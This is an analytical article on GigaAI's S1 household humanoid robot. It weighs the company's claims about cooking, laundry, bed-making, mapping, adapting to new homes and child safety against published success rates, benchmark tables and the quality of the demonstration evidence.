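Xianglu's founder, Yang Jiancheng, also said the system is over 99 per cent accurate on dishes it has trained on thoroughly, but that accuracy can fall to about 77 per cent with unfamiliar ingredients. His definition of accuracy isn't clear from the article, but if it means the share of dishes that turn out well, unfamiliar ingredients can raise the failure rate from less than one in a hundred to nearly one in four.

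Xianglu's machine has an easier physical task than the S1. *Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a robotic wok with a system that dispenses ingredients, so the machine doesn't need to carry a pan or find a spatula. The S1 has to handle utensils and judge the food at the same time. A household robot could avoid much of this difficulty by loading an automatic wok, much as it loads a washing machine.

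GigaAI hasn't offered comparable evidence for the S1's cooking. Ye Yun told China Daily that the robot copes with deliberate disruption, but gave no cooking example. The company could easily provide one by adding a splash of water or a third egg, or by turning up the burner halfway through.

### What a proper test would report

Holson set a suitable task in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a series of challenges for robots. The robot must cook a sunny-side-up egg and get it onto a plate with the yolk still runny, and the developer must submit an uncut video. Requiring a runny yolk stops the robot from cooking the egg solid to make it easier to move. Holson slides an egg onto a plate unbroken only about two times in three, so a tester should also measure how often people succeed.

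Uncut footage is a minimal standard that other developers have met. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a video, shared by the company's founder, of a humanoid making a burger in one continuous take, played at four times normal speed. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist quoted in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, regards the lack of a single shot of a whole task as a sign that the robot doesn't do it well. GigaAI would also have to report every attempt, including the failures. Sixty dishes without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

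Those dishes should come from many kitchens, and GigaAI should state how much the robot practised in each. Epoch AI advises against assuming that a skill transfers to a new setting unless the developer has shown that it does. Holson warns that even a different table and different lighting can make an impressive robot fail, and estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data. Kitchens also differ in less visible ways. For example, gas and induction hobs heat a pan differently, and pans that look alike may have different weights.

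The report should count all human help, not only the share of time the robot is under remote control. Someone who cracks the eggs, chops the tomatoes and sets the burner has done much of the cooking before the robot starts. Cleaning up any egg the robot leaves on the hob also counts.

Finally, people need to taste the food. The University of Cambridge's *A good egg* describes how Fumiya Iida's team trained a robot in 2020 to make omelettes, from cracking the eggs to plating them. The tasters compared omelettes with one another because people are poor at giving absolute scores for taste, and the team used a statistical method that gets as much information as possible from a small number of omelettes. GigaAI could similarly ask tasters to compare the S1's dish with a home cook's, without telling them which is which.

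Seasoning needs its own check because food can look right but be under-seasoned. Cambridge researchers later trained a robot to taste a dish of eggs and tomatoes at different stages of chewing and judge whether it had enough seasoning, according to the University of Cambridge's *Taste of the future*. For the S1's version, tasters should also score the eggs and the tomatoes separately. Eggs set quickly, while tomatoes take longer to soften and vary in how much water they release, so a robot following a fixed timetable could cook one well and spoil the other.

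## Laundry, beds and curtains

In GigaAI's videos, the S1 opens curtains, loads a washing machine, hangs out the wet clothes and makes a bed. All these chores involve cloth, a deformable object whose shape changes when the robot handles it. A robot can describe a mug's position and orientation with six numbers, three for each. Even a crude description of a towel, as a grid of 20 by 20 points, takes 1,200 numbers, because each point has three coordinates.

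Cloth also hides parts of itself. A crumpled shirt may have a sleeve tucked inside, where the cameras can't see it, and a gripper that closes on a fold may pick up two layers instead of one. Every touch rearranges the cloth, probably into a shape that doesn't exactly match any recording in the training data. Ye and colleagues point out that a robot therefore can't fold clothes by replaying a memorised movement. It has to keep finding new places to grip.

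Success is also harder to define for folding a shirt than for putting a mug on a shelf, because a shirt can be folded more or less neatly. A success rate for folding therefore depends heavily on the tester's standards.

### Curtains and the washing machine

Opening a curtain is probably the easiest of these chores, because the rail holds the top edge and lets it move only sideways. The robot has to grip the loose edge and pull in roughly a straight line, and the way the folds fall doesn't matter. If the gripper slips, the robot can grip the curtain again.

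The main difficulty in drawing curtains is the distance. If two curtains cover a window two metres wide, each has to travel about a metre, so the robot must either sweep its arm a long way or drive its base while holding the curtain. It also has to detect resistance, since pulling hard on a jammed hook could bring down the rail. In its account of the footage, eWeek doesn't mention whether the robot drove while pulling or how far the curtain moved.

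Loading a washing machine takes more steps. The robot has to unlatch the door and swing it open, then lift clothes out of a basket and push them through a round opening. This is much easier than folding because the clothes can go in crumpled. But the gripper can fail to pick anything up or drop a sock, and a sleeve left hanging over the rim can stop the door from closing. The robot therefore has to check the basket, the floor and the door seal before it closes the door.

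Chen and Liu don't mention adding detergent, choosing a programme or taking out the wet clothes in their description of the company's video. A person could have done any of these steps between shots. Emptying the drum is probably harder than filling it, because a spin cycle twists sleeves and trouser legs together and presses them against the wall.

The June demonstration in the Wuhan flat is somewhat better evidence because one of the S1 robots took clothes out of a dryer. This also requires reaching into a drum, although dry clothes are lighter and tangle less than wet ones.

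### Putting a shirt on a hanger

Hanging a shirt requires two arms, one to hold the hanger and the other to open the collar and pull one shoulder of the shirt over one end. The robot must then keep that shoulder in place while it works the other end into the opposite shoulder. If either arm moves too far, the shirt slides off or the collar stretches. The cloth also covers the ends of the hanger during the most delicate part, so the cameras can show only the bulge each end makes under the fabric.

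Wet cloth makes all this harder because it is heavy and sticks to itself. The last step, hooking the hanger over a rail, is much simpler if the rail is low enough to reach, because the hook is rigid and the robot can see both it and the rail.

The photographs of the S1 hanging laundry may show only this last step, since a person could have put the shirt on the hanger beforehand. The company's video could settle this if it shows the robot inserting the hanger in one uncut shot, but neither eWeek nor Chen and Liu describe that moment. The video's laundry sequence must have at least one cut, because the robot hangs up wet clothes and then folds them once they are dry.

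### Making a bed

A bed is harder still because the sheet is wider than the robot's reach. On a bed 1.8 metres wide, the robot has to pull the sheet from one side, then drive around and pull from the other. If one side of the bed is against a wall, the robot would have to lean across or pull from the foot.

Each pull can also undo part of an earlier one. Suppose the sheet is 20 centimetres out of place on one side, and straightening that side drags the opposite edge out of place by 40 per cent of the distance. The robot then has to correct an 8-centimetre error on the opposite side, which shifts the first side by 3.2 centimetres. Correcting that shifts the opposite side by about 1.3 centimetres. A person often avoids this by tucking in one side or holding it down with a knee.

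The robot may be unable to see one side of the bed while it is on the other, so it needs to remember what it has already straightened or go back and check. It must also keep its wheels off any bedding that hangs to the floor.

"Making the bed" can also mean something much easier, such as pulling up a duvet and putting a pillow on top. A duvet is thick enough to roughly keep its shape, and it doesn't matter if it lies a few centimetres off centre. Neither eWeek nor Chen and Liu specify whether the robot in the footage changed a sheet, smoothed one or only rearranged a duvet.

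### Folding, where GigaAI has measurements

GigaAI has published no real-robot success rates for opening curtains, hanging clothes or making beds. Its cloth tests mostly involve folding, which the S1 also did in the June demonstration. Shen and Du don't report how many garments it folded, how long each one took or how neat the results were.

Ye and colleagues compared three vision-language networks on real robots to choose the base model inside GigaBrain-0.7's System 1. The experiment produced GigaAI's lowest folding result.

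| Base model | Parameters, including the action expert | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 | 3.5 billion | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 billion | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.5 billion | 100% | 92% | 0% |

Gemma 4's desk test was easier because the positions of the objects varied less. It also did best with fruit, but it never folded a shirt. GigaAI chose PaliGemma2, the smallest of the three, largely because it was the only one that folded any shirts. The three versions also differed in image resolution, so the experiment doesn't show that small models are better with cloth.

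GigaAI usually runs 10 to 20 trials per test, so 30 per cent means three to six folded shirts. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 60 per cent. If PaliGemma2 and an equally good model had ten trials each and folded three shirts between them, PaliGemma2 would fold all three about one time in ten. Two other designs that connected PaliGemma2 to the action expert differently also never folded a shirt, so the base model alone doesn't explain the successes. Folding was the hardest of the three tasks for every design, though Qwen3.5 did almost as badly with fruit.

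### More robot data helped most with cloth

Ye and colleagues also trained the model on progressively larger parts of their robot data and tested each version on handling fruit and on folding clothes that started in a heap. As the data grew, performance with fruit improved fairly smoothly, while folding improved much more sharply. They attribute the difference to cloth's wider range of intermediate states, more of which are missing from a small dataset.

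They describe the sharp improvement as a sign of abilities emerging with scale. It could have a more ordinary cause, because folding takes many steps and a trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the whole job. Suppose more data raises the chance of getting each step right from 70 to 90 per cent. The success rate on a one-step fruit task would rise by the same 20 points, but on a six-step fold it would rise from 12 to 53 per cent ($0.7^6 \approx 0.12$ and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). Folding would seem to improve suddenly even though the robot's individual movements had improved no faster than before.

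If folding depends this strongly on the amount of data, recordings from homes could help the S1 a great deal, and a robot with few recordings of bedsheets might be nearly useless at folding them.

Some of the training data can come from people instead of robots. Ye and colleagues started with 3,000 hours of robot recordings and added the same amount of footage from hand-held grippers or first-person video of people at work. Each addition improved performance, and adding both worked best. The advantage remained after training on the specific task. This is especially useful for bed-making, because filming people making beds in a hundred homes is much cheaper than steering a robot through the task in each one.

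### Folding clothes in 75 seconds

GigaAI's best folding result comes from its tests of System 3, the world model that gives GigaBrain-0.7 a predicted picture of the next goal and a label for progress. Ye and colleagues tested GigaBrain-0.7 with neither signal, with each one separately and with both. An AgileX PiPER, a low-cost two-armed tabletop robot, folded clothes, a variant called the PiPER-X wrapped gifts, and GigaAI's own Maker H01 sorted cubes.

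| Signals from System 3 | Folding: success | Folding: average score | Folding: average time | Gift wrapping: success | Cube sorting: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.3% | 107 s | 0% | 40% |
| Predicted picture | 100% | 81.7% | 83 s | 20% | 50% |
| Progress label | 100% | 85.0% | 79 s | 60% | 45% |
| Both | 100% | 88.3% | 75 s | 80% | 55% |

Every version folded the clothes, so the signals could improve only the speed and the score. Together they cut the average time by 30 per cent, so that ten garments took twelve and a half minutes instead of almost eighteen. That is far quicker than the ten minutes per garment in press reports about household robots, but the clothes were already on a table in front of PiPER, which didn't have to fetch them or put them away.

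Completing a task doesn't necessarily mean doing it well. The version without signals completed every fold but scored only 68.3 per cent, so it must have lost points for something other than failing to finish, perhaps clumsy intermediate steps or an untidy result.

Gift wrapping is the strongest evidence that System 3 helps. A rise from zero to 80 per cent is too large to be luck, even with only ten trials per version. The cube results are much weaker evidence. Rates of 45 and 55 per cent imply about 20 trials, so the improvement from 40 to 55 per cent is three extra successes. But the average cube score rose from 55.0 to 87.5 per cent, which suggests that H01 got further before it failed.

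### Why 30 per cent and 100 per cent don't conflict

The two folding results come from models at different stages of training. Ye and colleagues compared the base models to pick a design before they scaled up its training. System 3's signals are introduced during task-specific training, so the versions that folded clothes every time had presumably been trained on that task.

The tasks may also differ. One test involved shirts and the other "clothes", which could include towels or T-shirts, and these are easier to fold than a shirt with a collar and long sleeves. The starting position also matters, because a crumpled shirt has to be spread out before it can be folded.

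Without task-specific training, the finished GigaBrain-0.7 fell between these extremes. On H01 it completed three familiar chores, including folding messy clothes and tidying a couch, in 40 to 80 per cent of attempts. On three out-of-distribution chores, again including folding, it succeeded in zero to 30 per cent. The S1 robots in the Wuhan flat had up to a month of practice there, so their folding is closer to the trained condition. The untrained results are a better guide to how a robot would handle a family's clothes for the first time.

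### The robot's body makes a difference

The S1 may not match PiPER's perfect record with clothes, because GigaAI's models tend to do worse on H01, the robot most like the S1. The gap is clearest in a comparison for which Ye and colleagues trained five models on each task separately. None of the tasks used cloth, and the closest was kneading play-dough, which is also deformable.

| Model | Play-dough, PiPER | Play-dough, H01 | Cube sorting, PiPER | Cube sorting, H01 |
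|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 100% | 79.2% | 95% | 41.7% |
| π0.5 | 95% | 50% | 95% | 8.3% |
| GigaBrain-0.1 | 95% | 41.7% | 90% | 20.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 85% | 20.8% | 35% | 8.3% |
| G0.5 | 20% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

All five models did worse on H01 in both tasks. H01's head and waist give a model more joints to control, and the robot's view changes when its body moves. GigaBrain-0.7 still had its largest leads on H01, where it averaged 74.1 per cent over seven tasks, compared with 45.2 per cent for π0.5.

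The 79.2 per cent result with play-dough is weak evidence of how often H01 would fold clothes successfully after the same training. Play-dough stays where the robot pushes it, and no part of it gets hidden the way a shirt sleeve can.

### Earlier results with laundry

GigaAI was already testing robots on laundry tasks in October 2025. It trained its GigaBrain-0 model on 300 human demonstrations of folding laundry with an AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot from another Chinese company. The model's success rate was 30 points higher than that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. In a separate test, GigaBrain-0 moved laundry baskets with PiPER arms and beat π0 by 10 points.

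GigaAI also tested whether a robot that had practised only on white clothes could fold coloured ones. It recorded 50 demonstrations with white garments, then used a world model to change the colours and textures in the footage while keeping the movements. The robot tried to fold ten different garments five times each. With only the original recordings, it did poorly on the new garments. When generated footage made up half of the training samples, it succeeded almost 70 per cent of the time, and when the share was 75 per cent or more, its success rate exceeded 80 per cent.

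Recolouring the clothes in a video is an easy way to prepare a robot for a family's wardrobe, but it changes only how the clothes look. A recoloured video of a cotton shirt doesn't teach the robot how to handle a heavy jumper that stretches or a silk blouse that slips.

Results had improved by February 2026, when *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that GigaBrain-0.5 succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time both at folding laundry with PiPER arms and at collecting laundry with a G1. It beat π0.5 by 5 percentage points at folding and by 10 at collecting. Collecting laundry is probably the closest of GigaAI's tests to loading a washing machine, though it doesn't involve the machine's door.

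The team then trained the model further on its own attempts and on human corrections, which brought folding close to 100 per cent. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 30 per cent over a rival training method on three tasks, including folding. But in the detailed results they attribute the 30-point gain only to packing boxes and making espresso, so the advantage in folding was probably smaller.

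### How the robot learns which movements helped

A folding robot needs some measure of progress, and cloth has no fixed position to check against. GigaBrain-0.5M* therefore estimates how many steps remain. In training, every step costs one point and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty, so the value $v_t$ of a situation at time $t$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. Wang and colleagues then calculate how much better a stretch of $n$ steps went than expected:

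$$A = \left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1}\right) + \gamma^n v_{t+n} - v_t$$

$A$ is the advantage, $r_t$, $r_{t+1}$ and so on are the rewards for the individual steps (normally −1), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps slightly less weight. Ignoring the discount, suppose the model predicts 400 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. If another garment has got in the way and the estimate has risen to 430, the advantage is $-50 - 430 + 400 = -80$. Training marks a stretch as good if its advantage exceeds a set threshold.

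In one of GigaAI's folding runs, the estimated value similarly dropped when a green garment interfered with the fold, then recovered once the robot moved the garment away.

Subtracting one estimate from another can be unreliable, though. If each estimate is typically off by 30 steps and the errors are independent, their difference is typically off by about 42, more than the gain in the example above. *A Live-Stream Robotic Teamwork for Clothing Manipulation from Zero to Hero* (2025), from the Hong Kong laboratory HKU MMLab, describes a model that takes two images together as input and predicts the improvement directly, taking into account which stage of the job the robot has reached. HKU MMLab found that this produced smoother progress estimates and higher success rates than subtraction. GigaBrain-0.7 still subtracts two estimates to produce its progress label, so GigaAI may be able to improve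 the robot's folding without collecting more data.

### How other developers compare

Physical Intelligence, the American company behind π0.5, has since developed π0.7, which it reports can reliably fold laundry in a variety of environments without task-specific training. That is a stronger claim than GigaAI makes for GigaBrain-0.7, whose success rates under comparable conditions on H01 were at most 80 per cent on familiar chores and 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different robots, clothes and rooms. Physical Intelligence also reports only "initial signs" that π0.7 can recombine skills for new tasks.

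Sunday's tests of its Memo robot are closer to what an S1 buyer would want to know, because Memo folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with hardly any remote control. GigaAI could test the S1 the same way and add hanging a shirt and making a double bed, the two cloth chores in its videos that depend most on coordination and reach.

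## Learning a home's layout and coping with change

According to China Daily, the S1 can adapt to the layouts of different homes. If somebody rearranges the furniture, it "re-perceives and reinterprets the surroundings in real time" and finishes the job. The article also says the robot carries on when people deliberately disrupt it and "becomes smarter over time" as a household uses it. These claims all appear to come from GigaAI's Ye Yun.

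A robot could have one of these abilities without the others. Many robot vacuums can steer around a chair that wasn't there yesterday, but they don't get better at cleaning. A robot that has practised for a month in one flat may be unable to find its way around the flat next door. Neither account of the June demonstration in Wuhan mentions anyone moving the furniture, so all four claims rest on GigaAI's word.

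### Whether the S1 keeps a map

According to some summaries, the S1 can map an unfamiliar home, which is a more specific claim than those in GigaAI's reported statements. The day after the launch, Gizmochina (2026) wrote that the control model lets the robot "react to different home environments". Four days later, Sharma (2026), in *Shiguang S1 Humanoid Robot can Cook, Clean, and Even Chat With You*, attributed a nearly identical quotation to Ye Yun, then added that the robot "can scan the layout of a room".

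Sharma credits Gizmochina for the passage, but Gizmochina doesn't mention scanning. The scanning phrase follows the words "To put that into perspective", so it is probably Sharma's own explanation, though it could come from the Chinese site IT Home, which Sharma also cites. Scanning a room's layout is close to mapping a home.

Reports based on the South China Morning Post's story don't mention a map either. eWeek and News Times' *Meet China’s new humanoid robot* (2026) say the robot interprets its surroundings. According to tech360.tv, it plans its "execution trajectory", which could mean a route through the flat or only the path of an arm.

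GigaAI has not said publicly whether the S1 builds a map, which sensors it would use, or whether the map would remain after a restart. It also hasn't explained how the robot stores the location of a family's towels. Ye Yun's statement about moved furniture could describe a map that updates quickly or a robot with no map.

Makers of robot vacuums routinely publish such details. The eufy S1 Pro, an unrelated vacuum with a similar name, uses cameras to avoid obstacles and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, for mapping, according to the *eufy S1 Pro Robot Vacuum Review* (2024). In *What should I do if my S1 Pro does not update*, eufy says the vacuum saves a new map only after it finishes a complete cleaning session and returns to its base. An owner who moves the sofa can therefore tell that the stored map will be wrong until the next full clean.

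### How a robot builds a map

The standard method is SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping. The robot needs a map to work out where it is, but it also needs to know where it is to draw the map, so the program improves both estimates together:

1. The robot estimates how far it has travelled from the rotation of its wheels.
2. A lidar or depth camera measures the distances to nearby walls and furniture.
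3. The program compares these distances with the map so far, and shifts its estimate of the robot's position until the two line up.
4. It adds any new surfaces to the map, measured from the corrected position.
5. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the program works out how much error has built up and spreads the correction back along the route.

Without the corrections, a robot whose estimated heading is wrong by two degrees will be about 35 centimetres off course after driving ten metres, which is enough to hit a door frame.

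A common way to store the result is an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and gives each one a probability that something is standing there. With squares five centimetres wide, the 150-square-metre flat in Wuhan would need 60,000 of them, which is very little data for a modern computer.

The S1 may have suitable sensors for SLAM. Ye and colleagues note that the first GigaBrain model used depth as well as colour images, so GigaAI has experience with cameras that could supply the distances. But the company hasn't confirmed that the S1 has a depth camera.

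### What happens in the map when a chair moves

Each reading from a sensor is uncertain, so the program combines many of them. It usually does this with log-odds, because they turn the calculation into simple addition. If $P$ is the probability that something occupies a square, the log-odds are

$$L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A value of zero means even odds, a positive value means the square is probably occupied, and a negative value means it is probably empty. If a square starts at even odds, each new reading changes the value as follows:

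$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an obstacle based on the new reading alone. If the robot detects a chair with 90 per cent confidence, the reading adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. An equally confident "empty" reading subtracts 2.2.

Suppose the robot detects the chair five times. The total is about 11, so the program calculates that the chair is almost certainly there. If somebody then moves the chair, the robot needs five "empty" readings to return to even odds, or a thousand if it had detected the chair a thousand times.

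Programmers avoid this by capping the stored value. With a cap of 3.5, the estimated probability that the square is occupied never exceeds about 97 per cent, and two "empty" readings are enough to bring it below even odds.

| | Chance of a chair, no cap | Chance of a chair, cap of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After five detections | 99.998% | 97% |
| After one "empty" reading | 99.98% | 79% |
| After two "empty" readings | 99.9% | 29% |
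| After five "empty" readings | 50% | 3% |

The last figure assumes an equal cap on the negative side, which matters for safety because the chair now stands on squares the robot may have recorded as empty hundreds of times. Without the cap, the map would show a clear path through the chair long after the robot started detecting it. A careful designer would also have the robot check for obstacles directly, whatever the map shows.

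With a low cap, two wrong readings in a row can erase a chair that hasn't moved. If one reading in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of two wrong readings in a row is 1 per cent, compared with 1 in 100,000 for five.

A sensor can take several readings a second, so the robot can correct its map of what is in front of it almost at once. Readings taken from the same spot tend to share the same errors, so five of them provide less information than five independent readings would. Corrections take longer for rooms the robot isn't in. If the family moves the dining table while the robot is making a bed, the map stays wrong until the robot returns to the dining room.

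### Maps that record objects and rooms

An occupancy grid lets a robot drive around, but it represents a fridge and a wardrobe both as patches of blocked floor. To put away the towels, the robot has to identify which patch is the bathroom cupboard.

To build a semantic map, the robot makes an ordinary map with SLAM while a vision network labels the objects in each image and depth measurements give each object a position. The program stores each object's label, position, room and time of last sighting. It also has to merge repeated sightings, so that a kettle seen from six angles is stored as one object. It can label rooms by their contents, since a room with a sink and an oven is probably a kitchen.

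Some entries go out of date much faster than others. A wardrobe may stay in place for years, but a mug may move several times a day, so the robot should treat the mug's last position as a guess about where to look first. Suppose past sightings give a 60 per cent chance that the mug is on the kitchen counter, 30 per cent on the desk and 10 per cent by the bed. If the robot checks the counter carefully and finds no mug, the chance that the mug is on the desk rises to 75 per cent ($0.3/0.4$), so the robot should go there next.

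Old and mistaken entries can build up over months of use. *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists poor long-term autonomy among the problems that have limited the use of service robots in homes.

### Working without a lasting map

Ye and colleagues don't describe a map in GigaBrain-0.7. The model acts on current images and a short-term visual memory. Its training included questions about whether one object hides or contains another and where there is free space, so it can judge some aspects of a room's layout from an image alone. Its action format also has a field for the speed of a robot's base, so the same network could in principle drive the robot as well as move its arms.

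A robot like this can handle a moved chair as it handles anything else, because its next image shows the chair in its new position and there is no old record to correct. Ye Yun's phrase about re-perceiving the surroundings fits this design at least as well as it fits one that uses a map.

This approach is weak when the robot needs something out of sight. If somebody in the kitchen asks for a towel, the cameras can't show the bathroom cupboard. The robot could search for the cupboard, or it could already have learned the route by practising in that flat. In that case, the network's parameters would contain a rough map, which would be useless after the family moved house.

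The S1 may combine the two approaches, using a conventional map to drive between rooms and a GigaBrain model to handle objects. Without seeing the software, a visitor could test whether the robot keeps a lasting record of where things are by carrying the laundry basket into another room while it watches, then asking for the basket the next morning. A robot with no such record would have to search, so if the S1 goes straight to the basket, and does the same with other hiding places, it must be storing where things are.

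### Moved obstacles, moved objects and new homes

"Adapting to change" covers problems of very different difficulty. The easiest is a moved obstacle, such as a chair in the hallway. The robot has to detect the obstacle and find a gap wide enough for its base, but it doesn't need to recognise the chair.

A moved or new object is harder to cope with because the robot has to use it. If the bread is in a different place, the robot must find it, recognise it and reach for it from a new angle. A new brand of bread may also need a different grip. Furniture can belong to both groups. For example, the robot has to go around a dining table to reach the balcony, but it also has to bring breakfast to that table.

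In a new home, the route, appliances, objects and lighting all change at once. Some of what the robot needs to know isn't visible, such as which cupboard holds the plates, so it has to open the doors or ask. GigaAI's Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that household robots need "far stronger generalization across scenarios and tasks" than robots that dance on stage.

Ye Yun's claim about disruption is ambiguous because China Daily doesn't specify whether someone blocked the robot's path, took something out of its gripper or merely talked to it. The claim that the robot keeps working until it finishes can't always be true. If somebody has eaten the bread it is looking for, the robot should report that the bread is gone and stop looking.

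GigaAI's claim about different layouts is interesting only if the robot needs much less practice in its second home than in its first. If every new home required as much on-site training as the Wuhan flat, the company's engineers would be doing much of the adapting. GigaAI has published no figures comparing the practice needed in first and second homes.

Developers are trying several ways to prepare robots for homes they haven't visited, including sending them out early. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Robot Cleaners Leave the Lab for China's Living Rooms*, an engineer at the rival company X Square describes sending robots into a "completely unfamiliar environment" because the new data helps them improve.

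Developers can also simulate homes in bulk. ACE ROBOTICS (2026) released a collection designed around Chinese households, with 300,000 real floor plans, 5,000 furnished virtual homes and 50,000 objects that a simulated robot can handle. A robot could practise moving through thousands of layouts without breaking anything, though the size of the collection doesn't establish how well the training carries over to real flats.

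In August 2026 GigaAI also agreed to work with Red Star Macalline, a chain of home-furnishing malls full of rooms laid out like real homes. According to the company's text on 中华网, the robots will start by greeting visitors, giving tours and patrolling, and the experience should improve how GigaAI's world model represents homes. The showrooms would give the robots a variety of layouts, but they are tidier than homes, and greeting shoppers teaches a robot little about household tasks such as finding a clean towel.

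### GigaBrain-0.7 on unfamiliar tasks

GigaAI's closest measurements are its out-of-distribution tests, which use objects, layouts or instructions absent from the training data. Ye and colleagues tested the general model on PiPER and Maker H01 without further training for each task.

| Robot | Average success, familiar tasks | Average success, unfamiliar tasks | Range, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
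| PiPER | 63.3% | 26.7% | 0–60% |
| Maker H01 | 58.3% | 13.3% | 0–30% |

Each average covers three tasks. For H01, both the familiar and unfamiliar sets included folding messy clothes. The other familiar tasks were tidying a couch and throwing away rubbish, and the other unfamiliar ones were sorting items and heating food in a microwave. Because the chores differed as well as their familiarity, some of the gap may exist because using a microwave is harder than throwing something away. A better experiment would repeat the same chore and change one thing at a time.

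The H01 average is also imprecise. If GigaAI ran ten trials per task, 13.3 per cent is 4 successes in 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 31 per cent. Even 31 per cent would be far too low for a household robot.

Ye and colleagues also describe simpler tests in which a robot had to pick out the right object and put it in the right container. PiPER did this with a pepper, which wasn't in its training data, and two containers that had never appeared together in a recorded task and whose relative positions varied between trials. H01 did a similar task with grapes, which were also missing from its training data, in a new scene. These examples show that the model can sometimes handle a new object in a new setting, but they are selected successes.

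Ye and colleagues found that the model did better when a task required movements similar to those it had learned, and worse when the objects, the scene and the combination of steps all changed at once. Moving to a new home often changes all three, so the model may do worse there.

### Simulated tests

GigaAI also tested GigaBrain-0.7 on three simulated benchmarks. RoboTwin 2.0, the most relevant to changed surroundings, has 50 tabletop tasks for two-armed robots. GigaAI trained one model on 50 demonstrations of each task, all recorded in clean scenes, then tested it in clean scenes and in scenes with randomised appearance and surroundings.

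| Model | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 46.0% |
| X-WAM | 70.0% | 25.8% |
| X-VLA | 68.0% | 20.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 62.9% | 18.2% |

The four rivals lost between 25 and 47 percentage points when the scenes changed, while GigaBrain-0.7 lost nothing. Part of this advantage may come from the model's general training, for which GigaAI took some of the simulated recordings from RoboTwin 2.0 itself. If these included randomised scenes, the harder test was less new to GigaBrain-0.7 than its label suggests. Ye and colleagues don't say whether the recordings included such scenes.

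The same caution applies to EBench, another source of GigaAI's simulated training data. EBench includes long tasks, precise handling and mobile manipulation, in which the robot has to move its base as well as its arms. GigaBrain-0.7 completed 33.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 28.1 per cent for π0.5. This was the best result among the publicly available models that Ye and colleagues compared, but they don't give a separate figure for the mobile tasks.

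RoboColiseum uses simulated scenes reconstructed from real places, which makes the images more realistic. GigaBrain-0.7 scored 0.68 for robustness and 0.82 for following instructions, but only 0.47 for spatial reasoning, or understanding where things are. It beat the other open models in the comparison on all three measures and on general manipulation. Spatial reasoning was the weakest area for almost every model, which suggests that it is still a general problem for this kind of system.

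| Test | Kind of change it bears on | Driving between rooms? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks, PiPER | New objects and arrangements | No, tabletop arms |
| Unfamiliar tasks, Maker H01 | New objects and arrangements, partly new scenes | Not reported |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | Changed appearance and surroundings | No, tabletop tasks |
| EBench | Mobile tasks, with no separate result for changed layouts | Not reported |
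| RoboColiseum | Object positions and altered conditions | Not reported |

None of these results measures how well a robot drives around moved furniture, which is GigaAI's most specific claim about coping with change. GigaAI also did not test the model's memory for layouts when it evaluated image understanding. It left out VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, because the part of the model being tested accepts only still images.

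### Learning through use

A robot can improve with use in two main ways. In one, the developer collects recordings of the robot's work, trains the network further and sends out an update. Ye Yun says GigaAI will use recordings from the planned home trials to upgrade the robots, which fits this method.

GigaAI has shown that human corrections can work on individual jobs. They brought success to 100 per cent on four jobs, including installing bearings with H01, where the success rate had started at 20 per cent.

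Ye and colleagues describe the process as a cycle that the company can repeat as new recordings come in. But somebody has to supply the corrections, and a family may not want to steer a robot's arm every time it misses a drawer handle. GigaAI also measured improvement at only one job at a time, while a household robot has to improve at one chore without getting worse at the others. An update that helps in one flat may also do nothing in one with different cupboards.

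The other way is to leave the network unchanged and give the robot a growing store of records. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes such a system. After each task, the robot records it in a memory graph, with links to its subtasks and important events. The short-term layer holds detailed images and movements, the middle layer keeps the events that affected the outcome, and the long-term layer stores lessons that recur across tasks, such as the conditions under which an action tends to fail. A home robot might record that one drawer sticks, then pull harder the next time. It could use that lesson the same day, without waiting for an update.

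The system's action model retrieves relevant past images while the robot works. In Li Auto's tests, it succeeded in 47.9 per cent of tasks on RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory, about 3 percentage points more than the best rival. On six tasks with real robots, the full system succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a rival model called DM0.5.

These figures show that memory is still difficult for robots, since the model failed more than half of the RoboMME tasks. But they measure memory for tasks, not for the layout of a home, and they compare different systems, whereas Ye Yun's claim is about one robot getting better. Testing that claim would require the S1's success rates in the same home in its first week and some months later, with a note of any software updates in between.

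## Stopping when it meets a child or a pet

GigaAI says the S1 has a "compliant control mechanism" that freezes the robot to protect children and pets, but reports differ on what triggers it. According to tech360.tv, which credits Zhu Zheng, the robot freezes on "encountering" a child or pet. eWeek and humanoid.guide say it stops on contact. Gizmochina also says it stops after accidentally touching a person or pet, and Sharma repeats this.

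To avoid hitting a child, the robot has to detect the child from a distance. A robot that reacts to touch can only limit the harm after it has hit the child.

tech360.tv and eWeek both drew on the South China Morning Post, which cited the Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily, so English readers have the claim only in translation. The discrepancy could come from a verb such as 碰到, which can mean either "touch" or "come across". If Zhu used it, both translations are defensible.

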